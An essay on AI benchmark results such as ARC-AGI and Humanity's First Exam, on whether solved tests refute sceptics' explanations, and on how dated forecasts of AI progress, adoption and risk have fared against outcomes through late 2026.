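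Chollet's test, ARC, gives a solver a few pairs of colored grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old answers should not help much. In 2019, Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach the test, which left open whether later neural networks could.

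The nonprofit ARC Prize now runs three versions of the test. Its *Leaderboard* describes the first two as tests of passive reasoning. The third consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them.

| Version | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3, 0 percent (2020); GPT-4o, 5 percent (2024) | An early version of o3, 87.5 percent (December 2024) |
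| ARC-AGI-2 | o3, 3 percent (May 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra, 95.8 percent (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models, under 1 percent (March 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra, 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with an adapted one (November 2026) |

The early figures for the second and third versions come from ARC Prize's papers, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the organization's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

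Much more than model size changed in this period. OpenAI had trained o3 on part of the public training set for its December 2024 result, and the model used far more computation than the contest rules allowed. Later systems needed less computation. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry scored 91.25 percent on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, compared with 24.03 percent for the previous year's winner. All the winning programs ran offline, so none could use a large commercial model.

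According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3 carries forward only the notes a model saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2, scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with the adapted one.

OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise at the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics. The model's score tripled when it could keep its reasoning between turns. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level with the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 completed all six levels with the new one.

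Constantin (2026) gives the sceptical reading in the headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It clearly matters, but it can't account for most of the progress. Leading models had scored under 1 percent in March, and Astra scored 62.7 percent in September without the adapted harness, which added another 37 points.

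Letting a model keep its own reasoning between moves also makes the comparison with people fairer in Firestone's sense. A person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and a test that erased this memory after every move would make people look worse too. Keeping the reasoning removes an obstacle without giving the model any information about the games. The standard setup is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

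### What a high ARC score leaves open

Chollet expected deep learning to fail because it learns inefficiently, and the evidence on that is mixed. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, so it learns the games quickly once it starts to play. But Chollet's definition of efficiency also counts earlier experience, and the model had vastly more of that than any human player. The scores refute the view that deep learning can't approach such tests, but not his view that developers can produce skill by supplying more data.

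ARC Prize says openly that it replaces its tests as AI improves, because it wants to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people. This is a sensible way to run a benchmark, even if it can look like moving the goalposts. But if each new version begins with scores near zero, a low first score is partly a result of how the designers chose the puzzles, and is weak evidence of how long the gap will last. The gap on ARC-AGI-2 lasted about a year and a half, and the one on ARC-AGI-3 lasted months.

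Gary Marcus instead saw Astra's success as support for building symbolic models, which he had recommended for nearly a decade. ARC Prize had found that the model wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and used this to plan. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of this kind. He adds that the key question is how robust the ability is, and that outsiders know little about how the system works.

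He has a point. But as with the variables that researchers found inside trained networks, whether the result also supports building in special machinery for symbols depends on where the notation came from. Either ordinary training produced it or OpenAI added a symbolic component, and nobody can tell which from the score.

### Easy questions that models still miss

On November 24, 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 questions that most people can answer without any expertise. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

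The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers also measured how often a model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. By this measure the five averaged 86 percent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the most consistent, at 92.4 percent.

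Some drop in accuracy is inevitable when a model has to get several answers right in a row. If it gets each answer right 97 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. Still, someone who wants to leave a model to work unsupervised needs to know the lower figure.

The five models also scored 100 percent when one success in four tries was enough. By Firestone's distinction between competence and performance, they have the competence to answer these questions but don't perform reliably. Vision is the weakest area and accounts for 73 percent of wrong answers. Longer reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text.

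The exam doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if such a failure would seem absurd. These choices make sense for finding weaknesses, but they guarantee that the exam contains more of them than everyday use does. It's also unclear how consistently people would count mugs if they had to do it again and again. The researchers don't present any of the failures as permanent, and they want developers to use the exam to make models more reliable.

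### Whether a solved test refutes the reason

Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, warned in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that his colleagues often understated what models could do. Many were reacting to hype, which he agreed was a problem. But he thought false claims about limits would damage the credibility researchers need to warn about real harms, and would leave people unprepared for more capable systems. One of his examples was a 2017 study in which distracting sentences fooled reading-comprehension systems. Researchers kept citing it as evidence about current systems after newer ones had become much better at the same test.

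Anyone who cites GPT-4's 59 percent as a fact about language models in 2026 makes the same mistake. But Dziri and colleagues may have been right about why GPT-4 failed. A later model's success refutes the prediction that models will keep failing, but it refutes their explanation only if that model still has the feature they blamed for the failures.

By this standard, the GPT-2 that learned to multiply nine-digit numbers is strong evidence, because it was a small transformer that wrote one piece of a word at a time, like the models in *Faith and Fate*, and differed only in its training. The result with o1 is weaker evidence against Kambhampati, since his argument was about models that do not spend extra computation on hard problems. The 88 percent score with code is even weaker evidence against Apple's claim, because the code does the long calculation that the network could not.

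If, as this defence holds, a claim covers only models without long reasoning or tools, trained with the methods of its day, then it gives no reason to expect that AI products will keep failing, since developers can change all of these. Few of the claims came with a date, unlike the bets and forecasts that some sceptics made, so their proponents could always say that the real test was still to come.

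Comparisons that change one thing at a time are the best way to separate the possible causes. Shojaee and colleagues, for example, ran the same models with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning improved results on medium-sized puzzles but only postponed the collapse on large ones. ARC Prize's two setups provide another such comparison. But for the models that have done best on these tests, outsiders can vary the setup and the tools but not the training, so they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from training.

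## Dated forecasts that proved too low or too high

Someone who forecasts that AI will reach a certain level by a certain date can't claim after that date that the real test is still to come. Some of these forecasts have been too low and others too high, often by a wide margin.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research | Machines will be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" a person can do. | 1985 | Far too high |
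| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop back-propagation | Within five years deep learning will "do better than radiologists". | 2021 | Too high |
| August 2021 | Paid forecasters in a contest | The best score on the MATH benchmark will be 12.7 percent. | June 2022 | Too low: it was 50.3 percent |
| June 2022 | Scott Alexander, a blogger | AI will correctly draw at least three of five complicated scenes. | June 2025 | Correct, so the skeptic who bet against him was too low |
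| 2022 | Tournament forecasters | AI has a 2.3 percent (generalists) or 8.6 percent (specialists) chance of a mathematical olympiad gold by 2025. | End of 2025 | Too low: gold standard in July 2025 |
| December 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | AI will solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. | 2054 | Too low: OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |
| December 2024 | Miles Brundage, against Gary Marcus | AI will manage eight of ten difficult tasks. | End of 2027 | Open |
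| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". | September 2025 | Too high |
| April 2025 | The *AI 2027* scenario | AI will automate coding and then surpass people, most likely in 2027. | End of 2027 | Open, and somewhat behind schedule |

### Too low in mathematics and images

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through a contest his group ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. One question concerned MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025, and Steinhardt thought the second figure surprisingly high. On the day the first forecast came due, researchers published a score of 50.3 percent, nearly the level forecast for 2025.

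The contest covered three other benchmarks, and two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent confidence ranges. The prizes were small, and the software limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, which worked without that limit. Samotsvety gave the MATH score only about a one in four chance of passing 50.3 percent even by 2026.

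Forecasters could learn from the surprise. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The next score on MATH was 69.6 percent, slightly below his median. His median for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was a little too low, but the result was well within his range.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a larger tournament from 2022, which brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. They gave the actual results on the tournament's four AI benchmark questions probabilities of 9.3, 7.2, 20.1 and 2.3 percent. A single surprise doesn't refute a low probability, since things with a 2.3 percent chance do sometimes happen. But if the four results were independent, the chance of all of them together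 would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 by the specialists'. These figures exaggerate the error, because improvements in the same language models produced all four results, but the superforecasters were still clearly further off than the specialists.

Researchers in the field also underestimated progress on harder mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites the survey in which they predicted that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict such a result. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

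Todd had expected faster progress than most people did and still underestimated it. One reason he gives is that AI began to improve faster in 2024 and he could not tell whether the new pace would last, so he forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also tended to think in percentage points, but when scores grow by a steady multiple, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20. Thinking in percentage points can make a test on which models score almost nothing look much further from being solved than it is.

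In 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could not reliably draw a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside it. Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that AI would overcome this problem within three years. According to Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI output, the terms were one accurate image in ten tries for at least three of five prompts. One prompt asked for a stained glass picture of a raven holding a key while perched on the shoulder of a woman in a library. Alexander claimed victory within months but had to withdraw the claim when reviewers found the images wrong. He later announced that he had won in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

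Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, agrees that Alexander won on the terms of the bet but denies that AI has mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole out of its parts. His objection has some merit, because a model that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten tries at each prompt, and a 77 percent chance of passing three or more of the five prompts. A model could therefore meet the terms without drawing such scenes reliably. But the people who bet against Alexander had accepted those terms and expected models not to meet them.

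### Too high about human work

Simon's forecast was about what machines would be able to do, and it was too high. Four decades after his deadline, they still cannot do all the work that people do. Early forecasters as a group underestimated how hard perception and common sense would be, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

His choice of twenty years was typical. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reported in 2014 that experts tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they are asked. If that is right, the number reflects the habits of forecasters more than the state of AI. A 2023 survey fits the pattern, with a median of 2047, or 24 years away. But according to the same review, the median had moved 13 years closer since 2022, so the earlier median must have been 2060, or 38 years away, which doesn't fit.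 Many experts changed their minds in the year that ChatGPT became widely known, rather than simply repeating the same number.

Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and he concluded that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The advice was wrong even on the longer schedule, because hospitals still needed radiologists in 2026. The claim about performance is harder to judge. In 2025 Hinton said that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for diagnoses, so a program could read scans better than they do without replacing them.

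### Ninety percent of whose code

Amodei's forecast about programming is the best example of one that was right in substance but set too early a date. He said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this false for September 2025. A year after that deadline, Anthropic reported in the documents for its stock market listing that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code (Ducellier, 2026, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*).

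The two statements cover different code. Amodei spoke of "the code" without naming a company, which most people would take to mean code in general. The later figure covers contributions to Anthropic's own codebase in September 2026. Anthropic makes one of the leading coding tools, and its engineers know it unusually well, so the company should reach 90 percent long before a typical bank or hospital. Its report therefore can't confirm the original forecast, but it does show that one company reached 90 percent within 18 months, three times the longest period Amodei had allowed.

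The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much human work AI has replaced. The same filing put the code contributed per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level. An engineer who still wrote as much by hand as in 2024 would account for only about 2 percent of that total, so AI could write the other 98 percent without taking over any of the engineer's former output. In practice, engineers have shifted towards directing the models and reviewing their output. Even if the forecast of 90 percent had come true on time, it would not have meant that nine out of ten programmers were out of work.

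Todd found that company leaders were the only group to be mostly too optimistic over the past 18 months, and only slightly. Assuming that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have worked well. Amodei's forecast falls just within that range. However, Todd derived this rule from a period of very fast progress, which gives no reason to expect it to hold in a slower one. The rule would have moved Simon's deadline from 1985 to 2025 at the latest, which was still too early.

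Another Anthropic forecast is now reaching its target date. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* quotes the definition, which requires intellectual abilities that at least match those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. The recent results in mathematics meet that standard in one discipline, but the definition also includes biology and engineering.

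### Two forecasts for the end of 2027

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The bet has about a year to run. They agreed on ten tasks and a panel of judges. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage should expect to come out ahead only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91 percent (20,000/22,000).

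The tasks include following the plot of a new film and writing a legal brief without invented cases. Three require work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. The other seven are not enough for Brundage to win, so he needs at least one of those three. Judges may disagree about whether work meets that standard, because there is no answer key for deciding whether a novel is great.

Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on the same list by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks him correct and accepts at most that AI could pass the reading comprehension task. This result is weak evidence about 2027, because on several mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, models went from low scores to high ones in less time than the bet had left.

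In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and surpass people. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, although their median estimates were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year because a project has many more ways to take a long time than to finish early.

The AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 scenario twice. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress through 2025 at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the figure to between 70 and 90 percent. At 75 percent, developments that the scenario fits into nine months would take a year. The figure depends a good deal on the method. The 65 percent came from averaging across categories of prediction. Averaging the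 15 predictions individually gave 75 percent, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

The individual results vary more than the average suggests. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5 percent. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which had apparently not happened. But it forecast yearly revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company by September 2026, and Todd estimates that Anthropic's was then about $65 billion. This is an impressive record for such a detailed forecast, though the predictions tested so far were the easier ones, because its most extraordinary claims are all about 2027 and later.

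### Ability and adoption

Forecasts of what AI can do have differed in accuracy from forecasts of how widely people use it. At the end of 2024, an online survey asked 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress, to make predictions about AI in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found their median forecasts of ability fairly accurate. On FrontierMath's advanced mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the best model scored 40.7 percent. The median forecast was seven points too high on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills.

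The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. Although they were unusually excited about AI, they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6 percent did.

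Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, found a different pattern in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated most other indicators, including economic ones to some extent. The organization's analyst doubted that all of those indicators mattered, because one mainly tracked supercomputers that do not run AI.

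Forecasts of adoption have no consistent bias because "adoption" covers too many different things. Companies can buy a tool within weeks, but a hospital may take years to reorganize its work around one. Todd expected revenue to grow quickly and most of the economy to continue much as before, and he was right about both.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate technical progress. The 2022 tournament also included a question about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The specialists' median forecast for 2024 was 60 times the amount the machines captured, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. Raising every forecast of technical progress in response to the surprises in AI would have made these errors worse.

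### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Many forecasts of sudden change depend on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction, under human supervision. In November the company said drastically faster progress was imminent, according to *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026).

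AI can do a large share of the work on a project without making the whole project much faster. Suppose coding takes 30 percent of a project's time, and running and interpreting experiments takes the rest. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 70 + 3 = 73 percent as long, so it goes only about 1.4 times as fast. In one survey, Anthropic's technical staff typically said that AI doubled their coding speed. The AI Futures Project argued that research as a whole would speed up much less, because experiments also need computing power.

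Faster progress overall does not show that AI is the cause. Todd dates the faster trend from 2024, but Claude still led none of Anthropic's research in February 2026, so the trend probably began for other reasons, though AI may be adding to it now. When the AI Futures Project graded its scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research was one of the measures behind schedule, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

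The most convincing evidence would come from giving the same research tasks to people with and without AI. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran such a trial with experienced open-source programmers, and those who could use AI tools took longer. But the tools dated from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Lifland and colleagues have turned the feedback loop into a forecast of when a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the simplest version of their model, Kokotajlo estimates that AI now doubles programmers' speed, that the gain over unaided work doubles every five months, and that the company would reach this point when AI makes coding 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives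 roughly May 2028.

The weakest part of the calculation is the doubling time. If it were ten months, the answer would move to early 2030, whereas a current speed-up of only 1.5 times would delay the answer by five months. Lifland and colleagues based the doubling time partly on Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity. METR's trial is a reason for caution about such reports, because the programmers who were slower with AI believed that it had made them faster.

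### What forecasts of ability can tell us about extinction

In the 2022 tournament, the median specialist gave about a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much, although both had incentives to offer their best arguments. The superforecasters' predictions about AI benchmarks later proved less accurate than the specialists', but that may not settle which group is right about extinction.

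There is a good argument that recent AI progress should at least matter to estimates of extinction risk. Such an estimate multiplies the chance that extremely capable AI arrives in time by the chance that it would then kill everyone. Someone who puts the first at 10 percent and the second at 4 percent gets 0.4 percent. If recent progress persuades her to raise the first to 80 percent, her estimate rises to 3.2 percent, even though she thinks the AI is no more dangerous than before. The superforecasters did expect slow progress. They gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that human-level AI exists, while the specialists gave 9 percent.

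However, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each person's accuracy on the short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. Predicting a test score requires knowledge of trends in computing and training, while predicting extinction requires judging what goals AI systems will have and whether people could stop them, and nobody has a track record on that. Underestimating the speed of progress also matters less when the deadline is distant. A superforecaster who expected powerful AI by 2060 would already have counted it in an estimate for 2100, so moving its arrival to 2030 might change that estimate little. Specialists may also be more worried partly because worried people choose to specialize in AI risk.

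The argument from accuracy is sound for anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress, but it doesn't support any particular higher number. The failure of all past predictions of human extinction doesn't help either, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one. We would see only failed predictions whether the risk had been large or small.

Two forecasts are more relevant to danger than those about olympiad medals. Progress was slower than forecasters expected on only one of Steinhardt's four benchmarks, which measured whether image classifiers could withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. In the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, forecasters gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, and the company did so. Forecasters were too optimistic about safety in both cases, though this is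 weak evidence.

### Why remembered forecasts mislead

People still quote Simon and Hinton because they were famous and wrong. Anyone who said in 1965 that machines would not do all human work by 1985 was right, but people don't quote that forecast. This selective memory can make experts' claims seem to fail much more often than they do. Suppose experts make 100 claims about AI and 50 of them fail. If people remember 18 of the failures and only two of the successes, the failure rate will appear to be 90% instead of 50%.

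| | All claims | Remembered claims |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 50 | 18 |
| Came true | 50 | 2 |
| Share that failed | 5 in 10 | 9 in 10 |

The experts were wrong about half the time, but someone who judged them by the remembered claims would think they were almost always wrong. This is because people remember 36 percent of the failures but only 4 percent of the successes, a ratio of nine to one. If the ratio were three to one, the same remembered claims would imply that 75 percent of all the claims had failed. Without some idea of that ratio, we can't tell from a collection of famous mistakes how accurate the people who made them were.

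AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". Of the five it had settled by August 2026, only the forecast of an olympiad gold came true, and the misses included forecasts by Hinton and Amodei. One in five is a fair score for such predictions, which tend to get attention because they are extreme. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh faced a similar problem, since their detailed case studies covered five famous predictions.

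The same effect is stronger for claims without a deadline. The claim that AI will never write a good novel could be refuted tomorrow, but it can never be confirmed. Every claim of this kind that has been settled was therefore wrong, even if many of the unsettled ones are true. Similarly, the claim that AI will someday write a good novel can only be confirmed or remain open. A list of refuted "never" claims is therefore no better evidence about skeptics than a list of confirmed "someday" claims is about enthusiasts.

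Tournaments reduce the problem because the organizers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers and score all of them. By the time of the first report on the 2022 tournament, 38 of its 172 questions had been settled. These covered subjects from AI to nuclear weapons. Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, did not beat a simple formula based on the assumption that nothing would change. The formula did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.
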